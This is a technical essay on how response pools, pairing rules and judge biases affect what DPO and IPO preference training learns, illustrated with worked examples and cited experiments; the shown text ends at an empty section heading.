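*LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) compares alignment to search. Many search systems use a fast retriever to pick candidates from the whole collection and a slower reranker to sort them. The paper treats the language model as the retriever, the reward model as the reranker, and the set of all possible responses as the collection. In these terms, a developer who samples several responses and uses a reward model to choose the best is doing retrieval followed by reranking. Preference optimization then trains the retriever on the reranker's rankings.

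A reranker can sort only the candidates it receives. *Towards Two-Stage Counterfactual Learning to Rank* (2025) points out that corrections for click bias traditionally assume a single ranking policy that works on a candidate set from a separate generator. In preference data, the generator is the logging policy, so candidate generation, which click research usually takes for granted, is the most important stage here. Jin and colleagues use their analogy to borrow training techniques from search, such as better choices of negative examples, but not to correct for bias.

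### Where the comparison with clicks breaks down

A ranker trained on raw clicks counts a missing click against a document even if the user never saw it, and click researchers use inverse propensity scoring to correct for these false negatives. In contrast, a response that the logging policy never generated leaves no record. The DPO loss contains no term for it, so its reward changes only through generalization from training on other responses.

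Preference data also reflect the options the judge was choosing between. Many recommender systems estimate an item's appeal from the users who picked it, ignoring the alternatives on the screen. According to *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (Krause and Oosterhuis, 2025), this creates two kinds of exposure bias. Overexposure favors items that the system shows more often, while competition favors items that it tends to show beside weak alternatives. Choice models reduce both because they predict each choice from the options shown.

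The Bradley–Terry model, a choice model for two options, can correct for differences in the opponents that responses face. In an invented example, response A has a reward of 1, and judges always compare it with a poor response whose reward is −1. Response B has a reward of 2, and judges always compare it with an excellent response whose reward is 3. A wins 88% of its comparisons and B only 27%, so a ranking by win rate would put A first. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these win rates place A two points above the poor response and B one point below the excellent one. If judges also compare the excellent response with the poor one, it wins 98% of the time, which places it four points higher. B is therefore three points above the poor response and correctly ranks ahead of A.

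The correction requires that last comparison as a link. In most pools a response appears in only one or two pairs, so much of the linking must come from the model's tendency to give similar responses similar rewards. Hager and colleagues found the same for two-tower models, where similar documents can link ranks even if no single document has appeared at all of them.

It also needs the right choice model. Krause and Oosterhuis compare two models for items with utilities of 3, 1 and 2. Both models predict that users choose the first item over the second 88.1% of the time. When the third item is also available, one model gives the first two items 66.5% and 9.0% of choices, and the other gives them 70.2% and 5.3%. A developer who assumed the wrong model would therefore infer the wrong utilities from the same choices. On synthetic data, existing choice models inferred preferences accurately only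 when their assumptions matched the simulated users, and a mismatch made them more vulnerable to exposure bias. *The Relevance of Item-Co-Exposure For Exposure Bias Mitigation* (2024) had earlier found no significant difference in robustness among the choice models it tested, but it found that the make-up of the choice sets was itself a source of bias. Recording the alternatives therefore helps, but the source of the pairs may still matter.

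The third difference is size. A search engine can list its documents, whereas Jin and colleagues' collection contains every sequence of up to $L$ tokens from a vocabulary $V$, or about $|V|^L$ responses. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a limit of 100 tokens per response, that is $10^{500}$. A model that samples from its full distribution gives each response a nonzero probability, so the requirement that everything relevant has a chance of appearing can hold in theory, even though an actual pool contains only a tiny share of the possible responses.

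### Four points of selection

Selection can begin with the prompts. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained models on Open Assistant 2, a public collection of conversations. They kept only the first turn of each conversation and dropped prompts with fewer than three responses, which left 4,603 prompts. A pool like this contains no direct evidence about how to continue a conversation. The HelpSteer3 rule that dropped a prompt when any judge declared both responses invalid tends to exclude prompts that were too hard for the models writing the responses.

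Selection next enters through the choice of models that generate the responses. In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) used the Magpie-Air pool, in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct generated every response, and UltraFeedback, whose responses came from a mixture of 17 models. Sampling settings matter even when one model generates every response. Jin and colleagues varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choice is. Within a certain range, lower temperatures produced rejected responses that were harder to tell from good ones, and the trained model improved. Much lower temperatures made the responses too similar, and performance fell.

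Dataset builders then form pairs from the candidates, and the same candidates can produce different pools depending on the pairing rule. Magpie-Air pairs the best of five responses with the worst. The widely used processed version of UltraFeedback pairs the best of four with one of the other three, chosen at random.

Selection enters last when the judge reads the pair, because some judges favor whichever response they see first. This order effect is the closest analogue of position bias in search, but the mechanism is different. Users are less likely to see a document placed low on a results page, whereas the judge sees both responses and the order affects its verdict.

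### Why bias in the judge needs a different remedy

An order effect can be written as a bonus $b$ for the response shown first:

$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2 + b).$$

Inverse propensity weights cannot remove $b$, because they change how much each comparison counts, while the order effect changes the labels themselves. Judging each pair in both orders can remove it. The log-odds in favor of response 1 are $r_1-r_2+b$ when it is shown first and $r_1-r_2-b$ when it is shown second, so their average is the true difference. Showing each pair only once, in random order, removes most of the problem. With a true difference of 1 and a bonus of 0.5, the better response wins 82% of the time when shown first and 62% when shown second. The average is 72.0%, close to the 73.1% of an unbiased judge.

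Swapping works because the order is not part of the response. Judges may also favor length, formatting or a particular kind of name, and these features stay with the response wherever it appears. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, add a term for such a preference to the DPO loss. Annotator $k$ prefers $y_1$ with probability

$$\sigma\big(r(y_1)-r(y_2)+\theta_k(\delta_1-\delta_2)\big),$$

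where $\delta$ is 1 if a response has the feature and 0 otherwise, and $\theta_k$ is that annotator's bias towards it. Ferrara and colleagues prove that the votes reveal how annotators differ from one another but not the bias they share. If every $\theta_k$ rises by some amount and the reward for the feature falls by the same amount, all the predicted votes stay the same. Someone has to decide from outside the data how often the trained model should show the feature, for example as often as the reference policy does.

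They added signatures to UltraFeedback responses and tested the method with simulated annotators who favored certain names. The model chose the two kinds of signature equally often before DPO, which raised the probability of the favored kind to 0.96. The added term removed 81% to 95% of this shift. With real annotators and response length as the feature, it removed about half of the lengthening that DPO caused. Frauen and colleagues observe that collecting more labels from a judge biased towards long responses only makes the biased estimate more precise.

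### Forming pairs by score

Pair formation is harder to correct than the choice of writers, because it usually depends on the scores. Suppose a developer samples $k$ responses to a prompt from the logging policy $\mu$ and a reward model scores them. Let $F(y)$ be the share of responses from $\mu$ that score below $y$. A response is the best of the $k$ if the other $k-1$ all score below it, and the worst if they all score above it. Ignoring ties, the chosen and rejected responses in a best-against-worst pool have the distributions

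$$\pi_w(y) = k\,\mu(y)\,F(y)^{k-1}, \qquad \pi_l(y) = k\,\mu(y)\,\big(1-F(y)\big)^{k-1}.$$

The table applies this to five candidates and compares it with two other rules. The first pairs the best response with a random one from the rest, and the second picks two responses at random and uses the score to determine which is chosen. Each entry gives a response's frequency among the chosen or rejected responses, relative to its frequency under $\mu$.

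| Score of the response | Best against worst: chosen / rejected | Best against random: chosen / rejected | Random pair: chosen / rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90th percentile | 3.28 / 0.0005 | 3.28 / 0.43 | 1.8 / 0.2 |
| Median | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.31 / 1.17 | 1 / 1 |
| 10th percentile | 0.0005 / 3.28 | 0.0005 / 1.25 | 0.2 / 1.8 |

Best-against-worst pairs mostly leave out responses with middling scores, so the pool has few comparisons between good and average responses. Dividing by $\mu(y)$, as an importance weight does, would remove the logging policy from the two formulas but not the factors $F^{k-1}$ and $(1-F)^{k-1}$. Removing those factors would require knowing the pairing rule and the scores of the candidates it discarded.

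A margin filter also selects pairs, keeping only those with a large enough difference in score. This causes problems when the same scores also supply the labels. If one judge selects the pairs and another judge with independent errors labels them, the labels still follow the second judge's preferences.

Suppose that response A's reward is one point higher than response B's, so each of four independent judges prefers A with probability 73%. The developer keeps the pair only if all four agree. They all choose A 28.6% of the time and all choose B 0.5% of the time, so A wins in 98% of the pairs kept, which is the win rate for a reward difference of four points. In general, keeping only the pairs on which $n$ independent judges agree multiplies the apparent difference by $n$. Weights based on how often the logging policy writes A or B cannot correct this, because every pair kept contains both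 responses and gets the same weight whichever one won.

Findings differ on how large the margin between chosen and rejected responses should be. Pan and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 in which larger margins helped DPO, and two others in which moderate margins worked better.

A developer can also keep the whole ranked list instead of forming pairs. Jin and colleagues trained models over three rounds of sampling and scoring, and compared a pairwise loss with losses that use the full order of the candidates. They evaluated the models on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges responses against those of a reference model, with an adjustment for length. Replacing the pairwise loss with the best listwise loss raised the win rate from 41.4% to 49.8% for a small Gemma model and from 36.4% to 40.3% for a Mistral model. Longer candidate lists also helped, with diminishing returns.

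### What DPO learns when chosen and rejected responses have separate sources

Pan and colleagues prove a theorem that connects the make-up of a pool with the policy that DPO learns from it. Let $\pi_w$ be the distribution of chosen responses to a prompt and $\pi_l$ the distribution of rejected ones. If each pair consists of independent draws from the two distributions, the policy that minimizes the DPO loss is

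$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

The result describes the best possible fit, so it also requires enough data and a model flexible enough to represent that policy.

A short calculation shows where the ratio comes from. With independent draws, the pool contains $a$ as chosen and $b$ as rejected with probability $\pi_w(a)\pi_l(b)$, and the reverse with probability $\pi_w(b)\pi_l(a)$. The odds that $a$ beats $b$ are therefore

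$$\frac{\pi_w(a)/\pi_l(a)}{\pi_w(b)/\pi_l(b)}.$$

These are exactly the odds of a Bradley–Terry model in which the reward of $y$ is $\log\big(\pi_w(y)/\pi_l(y)\big)$, and DPO recovers that reward. Pan and colleagues' theorem assumes independence, and they stress that it does not assume that judges follow the Bradley–Terry model. Independence makes the pairs look as if they came from such a model, but its reward may have little to do with what any judge thinks.

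Independence is a strong assumption when a judge reads both responses, because the label then depends on the pair. Suppose three responses have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, every pair is equally common, and judges follow the Bradley–Terry model. The responses win 80.6%, 50% and 19.4% of their comparisons. The ratio formula would put the first response 1.42 points above the second, because it uses only each response's overall win rate. DPO, trained on the actual pairs, would recover the correct difference of 1.

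The theorem fits better when the two responses in a pair come from different models, as in the Olmo 3 pairs, where a larger and a smaller Qwen model answer separately. The formula then rewards whatever is more typical of the larger model, whether or not it is an improvement. The experiment by Blank and colleagues is consistent with this. The larger model gives in to users' objections more readily, and training on these pairs transferred that tendency to the trained model. Swapping the labels, which inverts the ratio, nearly eliminated it.

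### Popular items in recommendation

Recommendation is a cleaner test because developers usually draw the rejected items separately. In *SPRec* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a language model recommends films, books, music or games. The chosen items come from the user's history, and the rejected ones come from items the user did not interact with. Gao and colleagues derive the same formula, with an item's popularity $p(y)$ in place of $\pi_w$ and the probability $q(y)$ of drawing that item as a negative example in place of $\pi_l$.

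In the usual setup, every item is equally likely to serve as a negative example, so $q$ is constant and DPO multiplies an item's reference probability by $p(y)^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, an item twice as popular as another gets a multiplier $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ times as large. Popularity in these logs also reflects what earlier systems showed. An item the user never saw can still become a negative example, so DPO has the same problem with false negatives as other training on click data.

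Gao and colleagues divided 100 items into five groups by popularity and trained a model to recommend them without any user history. SFT shifted recommendations slightly towards the most popular group, while DPO with random negatives moved almost all of them to that group.

The remedy is to take the negative examples from the model's own recommendations and renew them in each round of training. An item that the model recommends too often then appears more often as a rejected item. The table compares two versions that alternate SFT and DPO and differ only in their negative examples. It shows the share of recommendations that went to the three most recommended items, and how often the correct item was among the first five.

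| Dataset | Top three items: random negatives | Top three items: own recommendations | Correct item in first five: random negatives | Correct item in first five: own recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens | 22.2% | 15.1% | 2.9% | 3.9% |
| Goodreads | 33.8% | 21.7% | 4.2% | 3.3% |
| CDs and Vinyl | 25.4% | 16.7% | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| Steam | 25.3% | 25.6% | 8.6% | 9.1% |

Concentration decreased on three of the four datasets, while accuracy rose on two and fell on the other two. Both versions used the same logged choices, so the distribution of rejected items alone can strongly affect what DPO recommends.

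### Testing the quality of chosen and rejected responses

Pan and colleagues instead conclude that, for chatbots, the chosen responses matter much more than the rejected ones. Two sets of rejected responses may differ only where chosen responses are rare, for example because one contains bad answers and the other terrible ones. The ratio $\pi_w/\pi_l$ is tiny there for both sets, so swapping one for the other hardly changes the learned policy.

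To test this, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had been through SFT but not preference optimization. A reward model ranked five responses to each prompt from best to worst. The researchers then kept one side of the pairs fixed and varied the other. These are the length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rates for 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts, compared with 12.7% before training:

| Varied side | Low | Medium | High | Extreme |
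|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response (rejected always the worst) | 25.8% | 26.7% | 30.9% | 36.5% (best) |
| Rejected response (chosen always the best) | 34.5% | 34.2% | 33.6% | 36.5% (worst) |

Improving the chosen responses added 10.7 points, whereas changing the rejected ones made a difference of at most 2.9. The pattern was similar but weaker on Open Assistant 2. But on UltraFeedback, moving from low to medium chosen responses slightly lowered the scores for mathematics and instruction-following. The rejected responses also mattered. With the best responses as chosen, using the worst ones as rejected gave the highest score on four of the five benchmarks, including a lead of at least 2.8 points on a test of truthfulness.

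A further experiment separated the effect of the chosen response's quality from the effect of the gap between chosen and rejected responses. Improving the chosen responses while keeping the gap similar raised the win rate by 7.1 to 8.7 points. Keeping the chosen responses fixed and widening the gap with worse rejected responses raised it by only 0.8 to 1.4 points. Much of the apparent benefit of large gaps may therefore come from the chosen responses in those pairs, which tend to be better.

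Pan and colleagues also analyze pools in which the chosen responses stay fixed and the current model keeps writing new rejected ones. For small $\beta$, the gradient of the DPO loss is approximately

$$-\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l)\big].$$

The second term averages to zero when $y_l$ comes from $\pi_\theta$, because the probabilities of all responses add up to one. This leaves the gradient of SFT on the chosen responses, plus a smaller term that keeps the policy near the reference. In the experiments, this form of DPO reached win rates of 19.0% on Open Assistant 2 and 37.6% on UltraFeedback, compared with 18.7% and 35.8% for SFT on the same chosen responses.

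Jin and colleagues found that rejected responses matter more in mathematics. They kept the correct solution as the chosen response and used four kinds of rejected response: an unrelated text, an answer to a similar problem, a wrong answer sampled at high temperature, and a wrong answer sampled at a more moderate temperature. The trained model improved with each successive kind. This is compatible with Pan and colleagues' theorem, because plausible wrong answers lie close to the correct ones, where a change in $\pi_l$ does affect the ratio. But in their chat experiments, the worst rejected responses worked slightly better than the good ones, so no single rule for choosing rejected responses fits both results.

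### Random pairs against best-and-worst pairs

If the chosen response matters most, replacing the worst response with a random one should reduce performance only slightly. Pan and colleagues cite experiments by Khaki and colleagues (2024) in which best-against-worst and best-against-random pairs performed similarly. Pairing two random responses and ranking them by score is a harder test, because the chosen response is then often mediocre.

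Matrenok and colleagues made this comparison while testing their new training method. Before training, a model wrote six responses to each prompt. A reward model then either picked the best and worst of the six or ranked two random ones. The table shows the average reward of the models' responses to held-out prompts after DPO. Half of the runs began with an extra round of SFT on the chosen responses in the original dataset.

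| Model and prompts | Extra SFT | Best against worst | Random pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | No | 0.1761 | 0.1804 |
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | Yes | 0.1904 | 0.1907 |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | No | 0.1820 | 0.1810 |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | Yes | 0.1891 | 0.1883 |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | No | 0.1491 | 0.1485 |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | Yes | 0.1452 | 0.1436 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | No | 0.1484 | 0.1458 |
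| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | Yes | 0.1480 | 0.1454 |

Random pairs won in two of the eight cases, only one of them by a sizable margin. When Matrenok and colleagues adjusted the reward for response length, random pairs won all four comparisons on Magpie-Air prompts and lost all four on UltraFeedback. Each figure comes from the best of nine settings for the learning rate and $\beta$, with one training run per setting, so some of the small differences may be noise.

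The formulas for pair formation suggest why extreme pairs need not be better. The ratio of chosen to rejected frequency is $\big(F/(1-F)\big)^{k-1}$ for best-against-worst pairs and $F/(1-F)$ for random pairs. If Pan and colleagues' theorem applied exactly, pairing the best and worst of six responses would have the same effect as using random pairs and dividing $\beta$ by five. The theorem is only a rough guide here, because the two responses in a pair are not independent. Still, it implies that much of the gain from extreme pairs could also come from a smaller $\beta$, and that any error in the reward model's scores would grow along with the signal.

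## When the source of the responses should not matter

Most of the selection described so far changes how often a pair of responses appears in the pool. There is a simple argument that this should not affect DPO. A comparison between two responses gives information about the difference between their rewards, and that difference is the same whether the pair makes up 1% of the pool or 20%. Extra comparisons only make the estimate of that difference more precise.

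The argument has four premises:

1. Preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, so each response has a fixed reward and only the difference between two rewards affects the judge's choice.
2. The policy class can represent the optimum. In other words, some setting of the model's parameters gives exactly the policy that those rewards imply.
3. Every relevant response has support in the pool, so judges can compare it with others.
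4. There is enough data for averages over the pool to match averages over the distribution it came from.

### The proof

Take a single prompt and let $\nu(y,y')$ be the share of comparisons that are between $y$ and $y'$. If the developer draws both responses independently from the logging policy, this share is proportional to $\mu(y)\mu(y')$, but the proof works for other ways of forming pairs too. As before, $p^*$ is the probability that judges prefer $y$ to $y'$. Write $q_\theta = \sigma(\beta h_{\pi_\theta})$ for the probability that the policy implies. With unlimited data, the DPO loss is

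$$L(\theta) = \sum_{\{y,y'\}} \nu(y,y')\,\big[-p^*\log q_\theta - (1-p^*)\log(1-q_\theta)\big].$$

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, split a loss of this form into two parts:

$$L(\theta) = C + \sum_{\{y,y'\}} \nu(y,y')\,D(p^*\,\|\,q_\theta), \qquad D(p\,\|\,q) = p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

$C$ comes from the judges' inconsistency, and training cannot reduce it. $D$ is the KL divergence for a two-way choice, which is zero when the policy's implied probability matches the judges' and positive otherwise. The writers of the responses affect only $C$ and the weights $\nu$.

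The first premise implies that $p^* = \sigma(r(y)-r(y'))$ for some reward $r$. The second implies that the model can reach a policy $\pi^*$ for which $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ equals $r$ plus a constant. This policy makes $D$ zero for every pair, so the sum is zero whatever the weights are. No policy can make the sum smaller, so $\pi^*$ minimizes the loss for every sampling distribution.

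We still have to show that no other policy does as well as $\pi^*$. Any policy that does must also have $D = 0$ for every pair in the pool. Since $\sigma$ never takes the same value twice, that policy must imply the same reward difference as $\pi^*$ for each pair. If the comparisons link all the responses, directly or through others, these differences fix every reward up to a shared constant, and the requirement that probabilities add up to one fixes the constant. The policy must therefore be $\pi^*$. This step uses the third premise, and the fourth lets us use a finite pool in place of the unlimited one.

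The proof does not require the reference policy to resemble the logging policy. Multiplying each pair's loss by a positive weight would not help either, since a weighted sum of zeros is still zero. Under these premises, there is no bias for inverse propensity weights to remove.

### The labels must not depend on the writers

The proof assumes that $p^*$ is the same in every pool. Keeping only the pairs on which several judges agree violates this assumption, because it changes the win rates among the remaining pairs.

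Pairs labeled by the source of each response also break it, though less obviously. Pan and colleagues prove that when chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently, the pairs act like Bradley–Terry preferences whose reward is the log-ratio of the two distributions. Pukdee and colleagues show conversely that any preferences that fit the Bradley–Terry model could have come from such draws. The Olmo 3 pairs therefore come close to meeting the first premise by construction. Changing how many pairs of each kind the pool contains would not affect their reward, but replacing either of the two Qwen models would.

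### Do preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model?

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, prove that the first premise is necessary as well as sufficient when the policy is unrestricted and both responses are drawn independently from $\mu$. In that setting, DPO has the same optimum for every $\mu$ with full support only if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. When a pool consists almost entirely of two responses, DPO has to match the judges' win rate for that pair. A policy that is optimal for every pool must therefore match the win rates for all pairs at once, and a DPO policy can do this only if those win rates have the Bradley–Terry form.

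The Bradley–Terry form is restrictive. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) notes that $n$ responses have $n(n-1)/2$ pairwise win rates, which the model reproduces with only $n-1$ free parameters. For ten responses, nine parameters determine all 45 win rates.

Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, turn the restriction into a measurement. Let $f(a,b)$ be the log-odds that judges prefer $a$ to $b$. Under the Bradley–Terry model $f(a,b) = r(a)-r(b)$, so going around any three responses gives

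$$f(a,b)+f(b,c)+f(c,a)=0.$$

The triangle-curl is the average square of this sum over random triples from the pool. Wills and colleagues prove that it is zero exactly when preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. They also bound the gap between the lowest loss that DPO can reach and the lowest possible loss by two terms. The first reflects the limits of the network and shrinks as the network grows, while the second is proportional to the triangle-curl and is not reduced by a larger network.

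Pooling judges can produce curl even if each judge follows the Bradley–Terry model perfectly. Suppose half of the judges give three responses rewards of 4, 2 and 0, and the other half have no preference among them. Together, they prefer the first response to the second 69% of the time, and the second to the third equally often. From these rates, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that they will prefer the first to the third 83% of the time, but they do so only 74% of the time.

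A reward model that always picks the response with the higher score also departs from the Bradley–Terry model, because it labels any given pair the same way every time.

It is harder to say how often real preferences depart from the Bradley–Terry model. Chen and colleagues built preference tables from the first HelpSteer dataset, with four responses to each prompt. For each pair of responses, they picked an attribute at random, such as helpfulness, and converted the difference in scores into a probability. After filtering, 118 tables had cycles (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A) and 4,924 had a consistent and fairly regular order, which does not guarantee that the model holds. If they had used one attribute throughout, the preferences would have satisfied the model by construction, so these counts reflect how often the attributes disagree more than how people choose.

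A small departure need not do much harm. Wills and colleagues measure how often a policy, relative to the reference, shifts probability towards the response a judge prefers. They show that this accuracy falls short of the best possible value by at most $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the excess loss. For example, an excess loss of 0.005 lowers accuracy by at most ten percentage points. But the accuracy is averaged over the pool's pairs, so a policy could score well and still be wrong about responses that are rare in the pool.

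### What IPO learns from a given pool

IPO does not assume the Bradley–Terry model, but that does not make it independent of the pool. Number the responses to a prompt, let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that judges prefer response $i$ to response $j$, and let $\mu_j$ be the probability that the logging policy writes response $j$. The average win rate of response $i$ against the pool is

$$(P\mu)_i = \sum_j P_{ij}\,\mu_j.$$

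With independent draws from $\mu$, the IPO loss has the same solution as the problem of maximizing this average win rate minus $\tau$ times the KL divergence from the reference. That is the objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) with the win rate in place of the reward, so the solution has the same form:

$$\pi^*_i \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref},i}\,\exp\!\big((P\mu)_i/\tau\big).$$

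Chen and colleagues write this as $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\cdot\mathrm{softmax}(\beta P\mu)$, where softmax exponentiates its inputs and rescales the results to add up to one. Their $\beta$ is $1/\tau$, the reciprocal of DPO's $\beta$.

An invented example shows how much the pool can matter. Response 1 beats each of the others in 55% of comparisons, and response 2 beats response 3 in 95%. The reference policy is uniform and $\tau = 0.1$, or $\beta = 10$ in Chen and colleagues' notation. The table gives the results for two pools, listing responses 1, 2 and 3 in order.

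| Shares of the pool | Average win rates | Probabilities after IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.540, 0.760, 0.400 | 0.10, 0.88, 0.02 |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.520, 0.515, 0.335 | 0.47, 0.45, 0.07 |

With the first pool, response 2 gets 88% of the probability even though judges prefer response 1 to it. This happens because response 3 makes up most of that pool, and response 2 beats it much more often than response 1 does. Response 1 has the higher win rate only if response 3 makes up less than a ninth of the pool. The trained model will hardly ever give response 3, so there is little reason for response 3's share of an old pool to determine which of the other two ranks higher.

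DPO has the same problem here. At its optimum, the implied rewards $\theta$ satisfy

$$\sum_j \mu_j\,\sigma(\theta_i-\theta_j) = (P\mu)_i \quad\text{for every } i.$$

The left side increases with $\theta_i$, so DPO's rewards rank the responses by average win rate. In the example, DPO's reward for response 2 is 1.11 higher than its reward for response 1 with the first pool and 0.02 lower with the second. The preferences have a consistent order, but they are far from the Bradley–Terry model, under which response 1 would beat response 3 in 96% of comparisons instead of 55%.

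### Which rankings survive a change of pool

In voting theory, a Condorcet winner is a response that beats every other response in direct comparison. Chen and colleagues prove that no fixed $\mu$ guarantees that IPO ranks the Condorcet winner first. For any pool with full support, they construct preferences like those in the example, in which one response narrowly beats all the others, while a second loses narrowly to the first but beats the rest by wide margins.

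If the developer may choose the pool after seeing the preferences, a suitable pool always exists, such as one made up almost entirely of the Condorcet winner. The winner wins exactly half of its comparisons with itself, and every other response wins less than half of its comparisons with the winner, so the winner has the highest average win rate. However, a developer who already knew the winner would not need the pool. Chen and colleagues suggest estimating preferences from earlier comparisons, but leave the method to future work. They argue that such pools are not unrealistic, since people and well-trained models tend to write good responses more often than bad ones.

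Preserving the entire order is harder than ranking the best response first. Chen and colleagues give a table of preferences over four responses that has a consistent order, but IPO cannot reproduce that order with any full-support pool. In another of their examples, changing the pool can move the best response to any position except last.

The order is safe under strong transitivity. This condition applies to any three responses in which $i$ ranks above $j$ and $j$ above $k$, and it requires $i$ to beat $k$ at least as often as $i$ beats $j$ and as $j$ beats $k$:

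$$P_{ik} \ge \max(P_{ij},\,P_{jk}).$$

A higher-ranked response therefore does at least as well as a lower-ranked one against every possible opponent, so no mixture of opponents can give it a lower average win rate. The example violates the condition because response 1 beats response 3 only 55% of the time, while response 2 beats it 95% of the time. Preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry model always satisfy the condition.

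Even then, IPO's probabilities depend on the pool. The next table shows the ratios between the probabilities IPO assigns to the responses, using Bradley–Terry preferences with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, a uniform reference and $\tau = 0.1$.

| Shares of the pool | First response against second | Second response against third |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 6.2 | 9.3 |
| Equal | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 9.3 | 6.2 |

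DPO would learn a difference of exactly one reward point in all six cases.

In this example, a pool with more good responses widens the gap between the first and second responses and narrows the gap between the second and third. Chen and colleagues prove that, under strong transitivity, shifting a pool towards better responses widens the gap between $i$ and $j$ if the advantage of $i$ over $j$ is concentrated on good opponents. This means that when the differences $P_{ik}-P_{jk}$ are ordered from the best opponent $k$ to the worst, the average of the first $m$ differences must be at least the average of all of them for every $m$. For the gap to grow strictly, it must also exceed the overall average for some $m$. The first and second responses meet this condition, but the second and third do not.

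Chen and colleagues argue that the condition is common for language models, where a few good responses compete with each other and a long tail of bad ones loses to all of them. Suppose preferences among 1,000 candidates follow the Bradley–Terry model, and ten candidates have rewards of at least 0 while the rest have rewards of −5 or lower. The theorem then covers every pair of good responses whose rewards differ by at least 0.13. A pool from a strong model would therefore make IPO favor the best response more heavily, and the trained model would give less varied answers, even though the judges' preferences had not changed. Chen and colleagues also study training in which the model keeps refilling its own pool, where the effect can build up.

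### Covariate shift and models that cannot fit the truth

The second premise concerns the model rather than the judges. Covariate shift occurs when the inputs a model receives in use are distributed differently from its training inputs, but the relation between input and output stays the same. Preference data fit this definition if the inputs are pairs of responses and the output is the judge's verdict.

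Whether the shift matters depends on the model. Suppose the true relation is $y = x^2$, the only inputs are 0, 1 and 2, and someone fits a straight line by least squares. One dataset has 60% of its points at 0, 30% at 1 and 10% at 2, and another reverses these shares.

| $x$ | True $y$ | Line from the data with mostly low $x$ | Line from the data with mostly high $x$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.13 | −0.80 |
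| 1 | 1 | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.20 | 3.87 |

No straight line passes through all three points, so any fit must trade error at some points for error at others, and it is most accurate where the data are dense. Fitting the first dataset with weights of 1/6, 1 and 6 on the three inputs would give the second line. This weighting is worthwhile if the model will mostly be used on high values of $x$, although it does not make the line correct.

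If the true relation were a straight line, both datasets would recover it on average without weights. The same weights would leave the expected result unchanged but make the standard error of the slope 1.5 times as large. Weighting a well-specified model therefore reduces precision without any benefit, which is the invariance argument in a simpler setting. The two-tower click models behaved similarly, in that the logging policy distorted their estimates only when the model could not reproduce user behavior.

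*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO finds the closest match to the true reward among the rewards that the policy class can express. The number of comparisons for each response pair determines how closeness is measured. If the policy class can express the true reward, the closest match is the true reward itself, regardless of these numbers.

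They give an example with three responses, whose rewards are 2, 3 and 1, and a policy with a single parameter:

$$\pi_\theta = \frac{(e^{\theta},\; e^{-\theta},\; 1)}{e^{\theta}+e^{-\theta}+1}.$$

The reference is uniform ($\theta = 0$). Raising the probability of response 1 necessarily lowers that of response 2, the best one. Comparisons between responses 1 and 3 push $\theta$ up, because response 1 is better than response 3. The other two kinds of comparison push it down. With $\beta = 1$, the DPO optimum for two sets of counts is as follows:

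| Share of comparisons: 1–2, 1–3, 2–3 | Probabilities of responses 1, 2, 3 | Average reward (2.00 before training) |
|---|---|---|
| One third each | 0.21, 0.48, 0.31 | 2.17 |
| 10%, 80%, 10% | 0.44, 0.24, 0.32 | 1.91 |

Training on the second pool makes the best response the least likely and leaves the policy worse than before. Only the second premise fails here, because the judges follow the Bradley–Terry model, the data are unlimited, and judges compare every pair. Gopalan and colleagues note that RLHF with an accurate reward model would have raised the average reward whatever the policy class.

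A language model has billions of parameters instead of one, but still far too few to set the probability of every possible response separately. Gopalan and colleagues conclude that, for a network of fixed size, the true reward typically lies outside the class. Wills and colleagues show that a network can approximate a reward as closely as one likes if it can grow without limit, so the two results are compatible. The second premise is therefore never exactly true, though the error may be small for responses like those in the pool. Neither result shows how large the error is for a particular language model.

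An experiment by Gopalan and colleagues gives indirect evidence. They modified DPO by adding an adjustable term to the reward of each training response, restricted to directions that should not change the policy RLHF would choose. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after the modified method. The size of the gain suggests that the policy from ordinary DPO was far from the best one the model could represent. But they did not vary how often each kind of pair appeared, so the result does not show that pair frequencies caused the gap.

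### One verdict per pair and the equivalence with RLHF

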